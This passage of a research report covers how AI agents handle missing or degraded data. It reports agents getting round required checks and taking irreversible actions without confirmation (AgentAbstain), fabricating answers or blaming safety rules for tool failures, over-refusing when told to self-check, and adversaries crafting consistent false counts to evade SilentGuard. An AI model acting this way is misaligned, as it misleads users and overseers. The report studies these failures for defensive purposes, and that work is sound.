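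Other incidents in the study resemble problems that researchers have produced on purpose. One component could not find a file it needed and ran without its filter for five days. Its log recorded the change, but nobody read the entry. In another, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operating system was also blocking some of the diagnostic tools, and the deployed system recorded their empty results as normal. An evening digest failed twice because the main model provider was unavailable and daytime jobs had used up the free allowance at the fallback provider.

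These incidents show that such failures happen in real use, but not how often. Wu studied a single system and classified the incidents together with Claude, an AI model that had also helped build the system and draft the paper. No independent person checked the classification. The study also leaves out failures that nobody had yet discovered.

### Reliability, control and the chance of detection

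For an attacker to steer an answer by withholding information, three things must happen. The disruption must affect the source while the agent is using it, the agent must answer anyway, and the remaining information must favor the answer the attacker wants. The attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Take the hotel with ten reviews, six of them unfavourable, and suppose that a dishonest owner wants the agent to see mostly favourable ones. Say the owner can make half of the reviews disappear in one attempt out of two, and that the agent accepts what is left four times in five. These two figures are invented. If the owner cannot choose which reviews go, the favourable ones end up in the majority 26% of the time, as calculated earlier, so the attack works in

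0.5 × 0.8 × 0.26 ≈ 0.10,

or about one attempt in ten. An owner who can choose the reviews succeeds in 40% of attempts. Trying again improves the odds, but each attempt is another disruption that someone may investigate.

An attacker who runs a source can choose which records to leave out, but one who overloads it from outside can't control which records are lost or whether the loss helps. Knowing that a fault will produce a false report also doesn't let an attacker choose what the report says. Nobody could have planned the story about Hugging Face, for example. Wu's explanation is that trouble on a platform was the most likely story to fit the words in the error messages.

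Attackers need much less control over an agent's output to make it skip a safeguard than to make it state a specific false claim. If a backup service is down and the agent carries on without it, the harm is the same whatever the agent writes. In the simulated attacks on protective services, targeted faults made agents drop a protection in about one run in six. That rate is too low for an attacker with only one chance to rely on, but high enough to worry a company whose agents run thousands of tasks. Skipped checks, refusals and out-of-date answers are therefore more plausible results of exploiting an outage than a specific false claim.

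People usually notice a large outage quickly, but they are slower to work out its cause and may never connect it to a wrong answer. During Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, staff at first wrongly suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, according to *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size*. It is just as possible to mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. When Wikimedia's engineers investigated an overload of the query service earlier that month, their usual tools showed no blatantly abusive traffic, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025).

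Wrong answers can stay hidden for longer. The silent failures in Wu's study lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. More than 4,000 automated tests missed them, and about 70% were found because a person read the output and thought it looked wrong. The contrast is partly due to selection, since the study included only failures that the automated checks had missed. Wu was also unusually attentive and set aside half an hour a week to look for problems, whereas a buyer who receives one tidy supplier report has nothing to compare it with.

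### Is there a documented attack?

None of the incidents above involved someone causing an outage to steer an AI system's answer. Where investigators have identified a cause, it was a software defect, a technical change or heavy traffic. The deliberate attacks on AI systems described earlier took place in laboratory tests. Real cases may still have gone unnoticed, because the people who investigated these outages were trying to restore services, not to check what AI systems had said in the meantime.

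One explanation is that attackers have easier methods. Planting false text requires only the ability to publish it, lasts longer and gives more control over the answer. People who cause outages often have simpler motives, such as extortion or protest, that don't depend on how an AI system reacts.

This may change as attacks become easier. Justin Cappos, who co-wrote the 2008 study of software mirrors, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI makes it "way easier" to launch cyberattacks but is less good at fixing the flaws they exploit. But AI would make other attacks easier too, so it doesn't necessarily make withholding more attractive by comparison.

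The other explanation is that such attacks have happened and looked like ordinary faults. To identify one, an investigator would have to show that the outage was deliberate, that it removed something the AI system needed, and that the attacker wanted the resulting answer. Few organisations would have records of all three. An attack in 2026 could also easily be mistaken for a bad update. Lichtenberg reports that researchers and companies logged more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Each may need a patch, and a security executive warned that emergency patches often go into core systems without full testing.

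A thorough search that found no attacks would be stronger evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. Suppose each attack had a one-in-ten chance of eventually becoming public. If there had been fifty attacks, the chance that none had become public would be 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. If there had been five, it would be 59%.

The first explanation is more convincing when the attacker is an outsider, who would have to cause a visible disruption and would then have little control over the answer. It is weaker when the attacker runs a source that agents already trust. That attacker can leave out selected records without causing an outage, so users of the source would have no fault to report.

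## How can missing or degraded information be detected?

A quiet failure isn't visible in the response itself, so detecting it requires comparing the response with something else. In the furniture maker's case, last month's record count, a second database or another query to the same database might reveal that the price database is half empty.

Language models often miss omissions even when they have the source to compare against. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it. The notes came from 500 pairs, each containing a correct note and a copy with a single error. Eight judge designs scored 79–94% at telling the two apart when the copy had added or altered content, but only 50–63% when it lacked a fact, where guessing would score 50%. The judges did better when they first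 listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct notes.

That detection rate is still low, but the approach makes sense because a model can check for a named fact more easily than it can tell whether anything is missing. An agent querying a database usually has no transcript from which to list the expected facts, so it needs another source for them.

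### Quiet failures in real services

Dip and colleagues built a detector called SilentGuard. They also measured how 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which programs request data from a service) respond to incorrect filter names. They sent each API an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three queries with a wrong but plausible filter name.

Ten services ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the whole collection with the standard success code. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. The researchers also tested two other mistakes. Three services silently dropped a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a bad date. When a request exceeded the page limit, six of the 14 services they could test returned fewer records than requested, without an error. In all, 11 of the 15 services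 failed without an error on at least one mistake.

The page limits are most like the supplier example, because an agent may treat a shortened page as the full set. But these services can be reliable in normal use. On nine of them, unguarded agents with correct documentation answered 92.1% of questions correctly. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation, the same agents gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs.

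### A sum that has to come out right

SilentGuard runs in the harness, and its main check is whether counts add up. Suppose an agent queries a catalogue of 400 records for the number that meet a condition. The harness then queries for the number that do not meet it and for the total. If the service applies the filter correctly, it might return 90 and 310, which add up to the total of 400. If it ignores the filter, it returns 400 for both filtered queries, and the sum is 800. The harness can therefore detect an error without knowing the true count.

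For a query with several conditions, the harness tests each condition in turn. Let *N*(*F*) be the count for a filter *F*, and let *G* be the same filter without condition *C*. The check is

*N*(*F*) + *N*(*G* and not *C*) = *N*(*G*).

This takes two extra queries per condition, so a query with three conditions needs six.

If the sum is wrong, the harness acts as follows:

1. It sends the agent's request again and releases the new result only if it passes.
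2. If the result fails again, it removes the count and tells the agent that it could not verify it.
3. The agent can try another query or answer that the count cannot be determined.
4. If the agent reports a count that did not pass, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it answers on the agent's behalf that the count cannot be determined.

When a service returns a list, the harness checks that every record matches the filter, that no record appears twice, and that the length matches the reported total. If the service publishes its parameter names, the harness also rejects any request that uses a different name.

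Dip and colleagues call these checks exact, because a service that applies its filters correctly should pass them. Where no exact check exists, the harness uses patterns learned from earlier good responses, such as that a price is always positive. If a pattern has held in *n* good responses, the harness estimates its false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2). It withholds a result that breaks the pattern only if this rate is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 good responses. Otherwise it shows the result with a warning.

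### Evidence, permission and enforcement

The main experiment separates three things an agent might need: evidence of the fault, permission to abstain, and a harness that enforces the decision. Seven open-weight models counted records in a test catalogue of 400, while the service miscounted in one of six ways without reporting an error.

| Protection | Wrong answers, average | Lowest and highest model |
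|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warning that the count failed the check | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0–4% |

Enforcing a second model's verdict on each result made little difference when that model could not see the extra queries. Agents gave wrong answers in 71.7% of runs when the verdict was only advice, and in 70.8% when the harness blocked the counts the second model rejected. When the second model saw the extra queries and the harness enforced its verdict, wrong answers fell to 6.1%. A checklist for inspecting every result left 72.3% of runs wrong, much like the "check each result" prompt that failed in Kraishan's experiment.

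Detecting a fault also did little good unless the verdict was enforced. The judge that saw the extra queries flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but when its verdict was only advice, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. In tests with an earlier version of the warning, agents showed some awareness of the problem. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. A careful reader could act on such a mention, but a program that extracts only the number would miss it.

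Permission to abstain made the warning much more useful but had almost no effect on its own. Agents that could abstain but received no warning still gave wrong answers in 73.3% of runs. They seem to have assumed that the answer should be a number, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of training that rewards guesses. Some models still ignored the warning more than half the time.

Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, also needed enforcement. Without protection, they gave wrong answers in 59.0–89.4% of faulty runs. A warning reduced this to 11.3% for Sol but left Terra at 53.9% and Luna at 63.2%. When the count was withheld, no model gave wrong answers in more than 1.4% of faulty runs.

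When the researchers instead told these three models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average. But correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models mostly declined to answer. When the harness ran the check, the models answered 98.1% of fault-free tasks correctly.

Having the harness remove the failed count also matters. When one variant rejected unverified answers but left the count visible, the GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in 33.9% of runs. The researchers had no logs to explain why. With the open models, about half of this variant's wrong answers came from agents that kept trying new queries until one passed, then reported that query's count even though it answered a different question.

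### The price of withholding

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. In runs with a fault, the share of correct answers from the open models fell from 16.4% to 2.4% with SilentGuard. Dip and colleagues calculated that if a quarter of tasks had a fault, guarded agents would answer 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Unguarded agents would answer 90%, with 24.6% of the answers wrong.

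Over a hundred tasks, SilentGuard would reduce the number of wrong answers from 22 to about two. Most of the answers it withholds are wrong, so the user would lose only three or four correct ones. If faults were rare, the guard would help less, but it would still do little harm, since accuracy on fault-free tasks was 84.9% with and without it.

A harness could instead try to repair the count by calculating it another way. Automatic repair produced correct answers in 57.3% of runs on the faults it was designed for. But when the researchers tested it on six new kinds of fault, it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified, which users could not have distinguished from correct ones.

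On the nine real services, the simplest check, rejecting unknown filter names, reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%. The full system did no better, at 21.3%. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to about 70% because faulty requests that had failed silently now returned an error, and the agent could often correct the filter.

### What the checks cannot see

The count check compares a service's answers with each other, not with the truth. On the six new kinds of fault, it only reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. Two of the six faults never triggered the check, including one in which the service matched word stems instead of exact words.

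The check caught a partial outage of the database in all 36 tasks, presumably because the loss affected the queries differently. It would not catch a loss that affected every query in the same way. If the same 200 of the 400 records disappeared from every search, the service might report 45 records that meet the condition, 155 that do not, and 200 in total. The check would pass because the counts add up, even though all three are wrong. The price database that lost its twenty newest sales could pass for the same reason. Dip and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the checks on lists, which can expose a record that does not belong but not one that the service never returned.

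SilentGuard was designed to detect accidental failures. An adversary who knew about the check would want the false answers to agree with one another, so that the sums still came out right. In a simulation of such a service, the check caught at most 2.8% of the false counts. Randomly choosing which conditions to test did not help. The researchers conclude that only an independent source can expose a service whose answers are all false but consistent with one another.

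Producing such answers requires control over what the service returns. Whoever runs the source has that control, but an outsider who only overloads it usually doesn't, so the check may still be useful against outsiders. This experiment did not test that. An attacker might also trigger the check on purpose to make the agent withhold its answer. A missing count harms most users less than a wrong one, but the attack would succeed if its aim was to suppress the answer.

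### Looking for documents that should be there

Many defences for RAG systems inspect only the retrieved text, so they cannot detect a document that the search left out. ActiveWizards' *The RAG Failure Taxonomy* recommends known-answer queries, which can detect such omissions. The operator collects questions for which the right source document is known, runs them regularly, and checks whether that document is still among the top results. In the supplier example, one question might be whether the firm delivers on time, and the expected result would be the magazine article about late deliveries. The test would fail if someone deleted the article, altered it so that it ranked lower, or added enough competing texts to push it out of the top results.

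The method covers only the documents that the operator chose to test. If a fraction *f* of a large collection disappears at random and the operator tests *m* documents, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If 1% of documents are missing, 100 tests that each check for one randomly chosen document have about a 63% chance of detecting the loss. If an attacker hides a single document out of 10,000, that chance falls to 1%, so it makes sense to write tests for the documents whose loss would do the most harm.

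Test questions can also show what a system does when a document is missing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses 18 "knowledge-gap canaries", questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the collection. The system should decline to answer them. Even a correct answer counts as a violation, because the model must have taken it from memory, and a model that does this will probably also answer when its memory is wrong.

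An operator can detect missing sources by comparing the index with the original documents. Oracle recommends a regular job that does this and reports counts, examples and failed test queries. The tool raghealth makes a similar comparison and lists passages to add, update or delete. A sudden fall in the number of documents from one website would be a clear warning. But if an attacker edits a page at its source to make it harder to find, the comparison won't reveal the edit after the next update, because the index and the original will match.

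Practitioners recommend known-answer queries and index comparisons, and both are sensible engineering practice, but the advice isn't based on experiments that measure how often they catch a loss. It is also easy to monitor the wrong thing. *SentinelRAG* (2026) plants invented documents in a collection so that the owner can later prove that someone copied it. In one test, a simulated thief deleted documents that were unlike those it had already retrieved. This removed 24% of the genuine documents from one collection, but 49 of the 50 planted ones survived. That helps the owner prove theft, but a monitor that checked only the planted documents would have missed the loss of nearly a quarter of the genuine ones.

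Other checks run before a document enters the index or after the model has written its answer:

- **Before indexing.** *Coverage Is Not Redundancy* (2026) studies a check that rejects a new document if the search would return it for too large a share of users' questions. This guards against a text that crowds out many others, but the blocker documents described earlier appeared only for the questions they targeted, so they would probably pass.
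- **After answering.** The completeness checker in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) splits a question into parts, looks for each part in the answer, and checks for gaps in numbered sections. If sections 1, 2 and 4 arrive, section 3 must exist. If only the last section is missing, the numbering gives no sign of it.

### Asking the same index different questions

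Researchers have tested one method of finding overlooked documents in more depth. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, describe an audit that they developed at the bank JPMorgan Chase. It takes a question that a RAG system has already answered and proceeds in four steps:

1. A language model lists the topics that the answer and the retrieved documents cover.
2. It writes five new questions about relevant topics that seem to be missing.
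3. The system's own search runs these questions, and a judge model keeps any document that adds a new topic.
4. The process repeats until it finds nothing new or reaches a limit, normally three rounds.

To test the audit, the researchers removed relevant passages from the first search results for 91 questions. The audit recovered at least 98% of these passages. However, the passages were still in the index, so the test simulates a search that misses a document, not an attacker who deletes one. Joshi and colleagues state that the audit cannot find information that is not in the collection.

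Their results also suggest that comparing several indexes can still miss relevant documents. They searched the same collections by keyword, by meaning, and by a combination of the two, and took 500 results from each search. Of the relevant documents that the audit found, 21.2% appeared in none of the three result lists for a collection of COVID-19 research, compared with 10.0% for the MuSiQue questions and 2.5% for HotpotQA. Human readers judged 123 of these overlooked documents from the COVID-19 and MuSiQue collections and found that 78.9% added something to the original answer.

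Several searches can therefore agree and still be incomplete. But all three searches used the same documents, so the experiment did not compare independent sources. Comparing indexes that two organisations had built separately would be more useful against deliberate removal, because it would reveal a document missing from only one of them. Any difference would still need investigation, since the organisations might have chosen different documents.

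The audit is also a poor way to alert operators to an attack. It costs between $0.59 and $2.05 per question, so an operator would run it on a sample. On one benchmark, it found a gap for almost every question even when nothing had gone wrong, so a gap is not evidence of an attack. An operator would have to watch for an increase in the number of gaps, which varied by about 5% between identical runs.

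### Proving that a search left nothing out

If the company that runs the search is the suspect, asking it more questions may not help. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu et al., 2026) describes a system for this case. The company publishes a digest of its collection before it answers any queries. If a customer later disputes a result, the company must prove cryptographically, without revealing the collection, that the agreed search method gives exactly those results when applied to that version of the collection. A company that had suppressed an unfavourable document or searched an older version could not produce a valid proof.

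In the largest test that compared the two designs, using an index with room for 65,536 entries, the new design took about 24 seconds to produce a proof, while the simpler one took 527. Checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. At these speeds, proofs are practical for occasional disputes but not for every search.

The company can still refuse to answer or to produce a proof. The proof also does not show which version of the collection is current. Qiu and colleagues leave that check to the application, which could use a signed public log, for example. The proof covers only what the collection contained when the company published the digest, so it would not reveal a document left out before then.

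### Could the agent have known?

Developers can use fault injection to measure whether agents notice bad information, but the results are easy to misread. An agent that repeats a false statement may have ignored evidence against it, or it may never have received any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in 1,191 runs with injected faults, in which agents worked in simulated shops and airlines.

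In one of the tests, the agent asked an airline's booking system to change a flight. The system reported success but changed nothing. An agent that checked the booking again, before or after telling the customer that the change had gone through, would see the old flight. In 101 of the 141 runs the researchers used, the agent relied on the false report.

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs that relied on the false report |
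|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The agents were misled in 72% of runs, but in only 12% did they rely on the false report despite having the contrary evidence in time. A single failure rate doesn't separate failures with that evidence from failures without it, so it can make models look more alike than they are. DeepSeek V4 Pro never rechecked the booking in its 30 runs and relied on the false report every time. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once.

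Small changes to the test also affected how often agents found the evidence. In a separate comparison, removing a cue to reread the booking cut the number of agents that reread it from 61 of 115 to 18. Without the cue, none of them saw the evidence in time, and all 115 relied on the false report, up from 76.

Agents also missed evidence contained in the tool's response. In another test, the tool reported an outbound flight correctly but, in the same response, changed the return flight's date to one before the outbound flight. Agents relied on the impossible date in all 149 runs.

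The same distinction helps interpret the SilentGuard results. Unguarded agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs, but few had made the extra queries that would have exposed the fault. The agents that reported a count after the judge flagged it had been warned. Fetching the evidence for agents would help in the first case, while the second calls for enforcing the judge's warning.

When half of a table is missing and the agent has no other source, a wrong answer is a poor measure of how well it weighs evidence, although the agent could still have said that it had not confirmed the table was complete. SSCBench excludes such faults because it includes a fault only if the agent could have found contrary evidence in time. A test of whether agents detect missing records would need to give them a way to check, such as a published record count or a second database.

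Automated grading can add further errors. A study by He and colleagues tested existing methods that use language models to analyse records of agents' runs. One of the best methods identified misled agents fairly well, but found the exact step at which they first relied on the false information in only 51% of cases. It also wrongly marked as misled 16 of the 30 agents that had encountered a fault without relying on it. The researchers recommend that anyone who claims agents ignored evidence also report in how many runs that evidence appeared in time.

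## Which designs limit the damage?

Detectors miss some gaps, so developers must also decide how a system handles incomplete information. They can limit the harm by choosing when the system stops, which sources it relies on, how long it uses old data, what it tells the user and how often it retries. The table shows what supports each measure.

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Stopping when a permission check fails | Older security practice, also tested on AI systems |
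| Matching the response to the stakes and to whether the action is reversible | Proposed |
| Independent sources | Older security practice |
| Expiry dates on stored data | Older security practice |
| Labels for missing information | Partly tested on AI systems |
| Records of where information came from | Proposed, with one small AI test of a related idea |
| Checking before a retry, and idempotency | Older engineering practice, also tested on AI systems |
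| Limits on retries | Older engineering practice |
| Spending limits and early stopping | Tested on AI systems |

### When to stop and when to continue

Failing closed can turn an attempt to mislead a system into an outage, but many agent programs fail open. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. They used an AI model to work out what each call had to guarantee, without showing it the code, and human reviewers checked the results. They found 146 places, across 30 of the programs, where the program responded to an invalid reply by using a default value or treating the failure as a normal result.

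A safety check that fails open, allowing a tool call when an error occurs, can keep later checks from blocking that call. In one program, an optional check uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty, unreadable or missing, the program allows the call. Two later guards are designed to block calls after an error, but they don't block this one because the first check has already converted the error into an ordinary approval.

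Most of these gaps were not dangerous on their own. Only 23 of the 146 were part of an attack that the researchers considered technically possible. Closing the gap involved would have made one of those attacks harder but would not have prevented any of them.

Failing closed has little downside when the missing item is permission. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested several versions of the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. When the agent's permission was invalid or out of date, the version that failed open carried out all 100 unauthorised actions, while the simplest version that failed closed carried out none and was no slower.

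The choice is harder when the missing item is a fact. The main official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person, but also that agents keep partly working when some functions fail. They suggest classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which can help an operator decide whether an agent should stop or keep partly working.

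A simple calculation shows why reversibility matters so much. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is right despite the missing information, *D* the cost of waiting, and *H* the cost of a wrong action, including the cost of undoing it. Continuing is better on average if

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *D*).

Suppose delaying an order for hinges costs the furniture maker €100. If the maker can cancel a wrong order for €25, the agent should order when it is more than 20% likely to be right. If the order is final and a mistake would cost €1,900, the agent should order only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

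These thresholds are reliable only if the estimates behind them are accurate. An attacker may choose a moment when the missing source matters most, so the agent's usual accuracy can overstate *p*. The low cancellation cost applies only if someone notices the mistake in time. Some of the silent failures in Wu's study lasted for weeks, so a 24-hour cancellation period could end long before anyone noticed.

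An operator could turn this reasoning into default rules:

| Situation | Default |
|---|---|
| The agent is only researching or drafting | Continue, and say what is missing |
| The action is low-stakes and easy to undo | Continue, and keep what is needed to undo it |
| The action is high-stakes or hard to undo | Stop and ask a person |
| The agent cannot confirm its permission | Stop, whatever the stakes |
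| The action makes the situation safer | Allow it if the operator approved it in advance |

The last rule follows *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models. It rejects ordinary actions when a check fails or the robot's information is out of date, so a network or clock failure can halt legitimate work. But the operator can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping all movement or asking a person for help.

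*POLAR* (2026) argues that reversibility is often a matter of degree. Some agent systems use a method from 1980s database research in which each step has a compensating step, such as a refund for a payment. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes classifying an agent's actions by whether they can be undone at a reasonable cost. The classification depends on the agent's tools, so the operator can complete it before a task begins.

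The agencies advise against letting the agent decide when it needs human approval, and examples in *AgentAbstain* (2026) show why. Some agents took irreversible actions without asking for confirmation, others got around a required check, and some stopped when they should have continued.

Asking a person works only if that person answers. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes teams of software-writing agents, recommends a backup reviewer and a time limit, after which the system skips the step, aborts or proceeds as best it can. If the action is hard to undo, proceeding would amount to failing open.

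### Sources that fail independently

Backup sources add little protection if they all share a provider. Suppose an agent can get the same price from any of three databases, each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are down together 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or one millionth, of the time, which is about half a minute a year. If all three depend on one provider that is down 1% of the time, they are down together about 1% of the time, or more than three and a half days a year.

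Even a very reliable shared provider can cause most of the joint failures. If the provider is down for a fraction *s* of the time, and each source is down for its own reasons for a fraction *q*, all three are unavailable for

*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*<sup>3</sup>.

If *q* is 1%, a shared provider that is down 0.01% of the time makes joint failure about a hundred times as likely as it would be without one.

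Operators can also check several sources against one another, which protects against quiet failures but makes the system stop more often. An agent that needs all three independent databases before it can act will have to wait about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.03% if any two are enough. Requiring two sources to agree also prevents the owner of one database from setting the price alone.

These figures describe accidents. An attacker can disrupt several sources on purpose, though this takes more work than disrupting one. Databases on separate servers may also copy their records from the same supplier, so a record missing from the supplier's data will be missing from all of them.

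The agencies recommend confirming the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. They also suggest using redundant agents to check each other's work. Redundant agents can catch a reasoning mistake, but two agents that read the same half-empty price database will probably reach the same wrong price.

### How long to trust old data

An expiry date limits how long a system can rely on a stored copy, as expiring timestamps do for software updates. Permissions can also have expiry dates. The agencies warn that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

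The right lifetime for a stored result depends on how quickly the information changes and how long outages last. The Bing failure of May 2024 interrupted ChatGPT's web browsing for about eight hours and forty minutes. A search result stored just before the failure would have stayed usable throughout if it were valid for 24 hours, but would have expired after the first hour if it were valid for only one. However, a 24-hour lifetime would let an attacker who blocks new results keep old ones in use for up to a day.

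A safer design has the harness check the date and remove expired data, or clearly mark old data that is still useful. Showing the model the date isn't enough, because the agents in the population example saw the date and still presented an old figure as current.

### Labels for missing information

A label should show the model and the user what is missing and why. For the supplier report, it might read: "Price database unavailable since 09:40. Prices below are from 3 November." The reason matters because an empty result can mean that no records exist, that the service failed or that the agent lacks access.

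Agents often mistake a tool failure for missing data when the tool doesn't distinguish the two. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested agents with tools that had silently failed. With neutral instructions, agents reported in 56.6% of cases that there was no data, without mentioning a technical problem. They blamed a safety rule in 0.25% of cases, which rose to 3.95% when the instructions emphasised safety. An operator who read such a reply might think that a safeguard had worked and not look for the fault. The tests did not include frontier models.

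The controlled comparison by Kaynar and colleagues suggests that clearly labeling gaps can reduce fabrication, but the harness can label only the gaps it detects.

The agent also needs permission to tell the user about the problem. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes company agents that are told to stay in character, share only certain data, and never send customers elsewhere. When a background service fails, such an agent may have no honest reply that follows every rule. In the paper's tests, agents in this position kept making things up, such as error codes.

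The harness can attach the label to the answer so that the user sees it even if the model omits it.

### Records of where information came from

A provenance record shows which sources and tools contributed to an answer. The agencies recommend that agents cite the origin of the key parts of a response, and that operators log which tools an agent used and what it retrieved. Such a log would help an investigator find out later whether a source was missing.

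Inaccurate records can do harm. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a way for agents to exchange information about themselves and their work, including how confident they are in an answer and whether anyone has verified it. In one experiment, a model combined the opinions of three small models on 15 tasks, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Information about the three opinions | Average score | Standard deviation |
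|---|---|---|
| None | 7.85 | 1.84 |
| Accurate | 7.65 | 1.21 |
| Misleading | 6.85 | 2.66 |

In the misleading condition, Prakash raised one model's stated confidence to 0.99 and marked its answer as verified. The combined answers scored one point lower on average than those written without any confidence or verification information. With only 15 tasks and such variable scores, the difference could easily be due to chance.

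The experiment tested claims about confidence. A plain record of which sources responded may be less risky, but it still makes sense to record facts the harness can detect, such as the time of a request, any error and the number of rows returned, instead of asking the model how reliable its sources were.

### When an action may or may not have happened

When a timeout leaves it unclear whether an order went through, retrying is safer if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order to 500 hinges is idempotent, but adding 500 hinges to it is not, so a retry should carry the same idempotency key as the original request, which lets the server recognize the duplicate.

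The agent can also check whether an action took effect before trying it again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested this approach in a simulator, using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model. After an unclear failure, a program around the tool runs this check and retries only if the action did not take effect. If the check is inconclusive, for example because the service is slow to show changes, the program waits and checks again. The program also uses idempotency keys.

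The agents had to activate a customer's account or record an invoice. The researchers ran each task 25 times per method at three levels of faults, 300 runs in total. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicated action.

| Fault level | Customer, plain retry | Customer, with check | Invoice, plain retry | Invoice, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
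| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The comparison favours the new method, because the researchers told the other agents to retry without checking and not to use idempotency keys. In a separate test of the customer task, agents that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, those that checked and then retried succeeded 72% of the time, and those that only retried succeeded 58% of the time. Checking therefore seems to provide most of the benefit. Both tasks were simple, and the researchers wrote the checks by hand.

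Preventing duplicates doesn't ensure that the agent knows what happened. Xu studied the two problems separately by replaying 96 recorded model responses through different versions of the tool-running software, with injected crashes and other faults. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and the results below were the same on both. A separate log recorded every change in the target database.

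In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full version never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions repeated one in 117. Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step in which the software checks the database after a crash to see whether an action took effect. The software still never repeated an action, but in all 100 trials where it crashed just after an action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. After such a crash, an agent would not order the hinges twice, but it could not tell the buyer whether it had ordered them.

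In a later experiment with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials. The other 34 trials involved a change that the database allowed only from a particular starting state. For example, a request to close an open case fails the second time because the case is no longer open. Developers can prevent some duplicates with this kind of condition.

The full version ran at about one-seventh the speed of the version that failed open. It also would not mark an action as complete unless it had saved a record of it. When faults interfered with saving, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, so a failure in the record-keeping could cause an outage. Xu's trials reused 24 cases and a local database, so they show how these mechanisms work but not how often they would help in a real service.

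### Limits on retries, time and spending

Retries help with temporary faults but not permanent ones. If a fault has a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, three retries are enough in 87.5% of cases and ten in 99.9%, so the first few provide most of the benefit. Retries may also add to an overload. If three layers of software each make up to four attempts, one request can turn into 64. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), when an agent keeps proposing an unacceptable tool call and runs out of retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

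Without a spending limit, an agent can run up a large bill before anyone notices. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending between 2023 and 2026. The cases come from public reports by users and developers, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Khan's spending limit reserves the estimated cost of each model call in advance and refuses the call if the budget cannot cover it. In 160 live runs, agents never exceeded the limit, and the software never wrongly refused a call. A simple counter worked equally well for a single agent. But when several agents drew on one budget at the same time without proper coordination, all 30 test runs overspent.

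The usual estimate cautiously reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call. A €1 call might need €5 of remaining budget, so an agent could have to stop with almost €5 unspent. A more precise estimate avoids most of this waste but adds about one to two seconds per call. The limit is also less reliable for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the estimate does not cover. Some slowdown attacks are designed to increase that reasoning.

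An agent could save money by stopping once it predicts that it will fail. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models' runs on tasks such as fixing software and managing a warehouse, then replayed the runs and asked the same model at each step how much more budget it needed, or whether the task had become impossible. Stopping when a model answered "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points.

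The saving depended on how readily each model gave up. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most, but it wrongly answered "impossible" at 6.6% of the steps in successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7 saved the least and made this error at 2.2% of those steps. The models usually detected failure late. In failed runs, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Operators can also enforce limits in stages. *SPOQ* recommends a warning at 80% of the spending limit, slower operation at 90% and a full stop at 100%. An early warning could give the furniture maker's agent time to finish its report and state that it never checked the price database.
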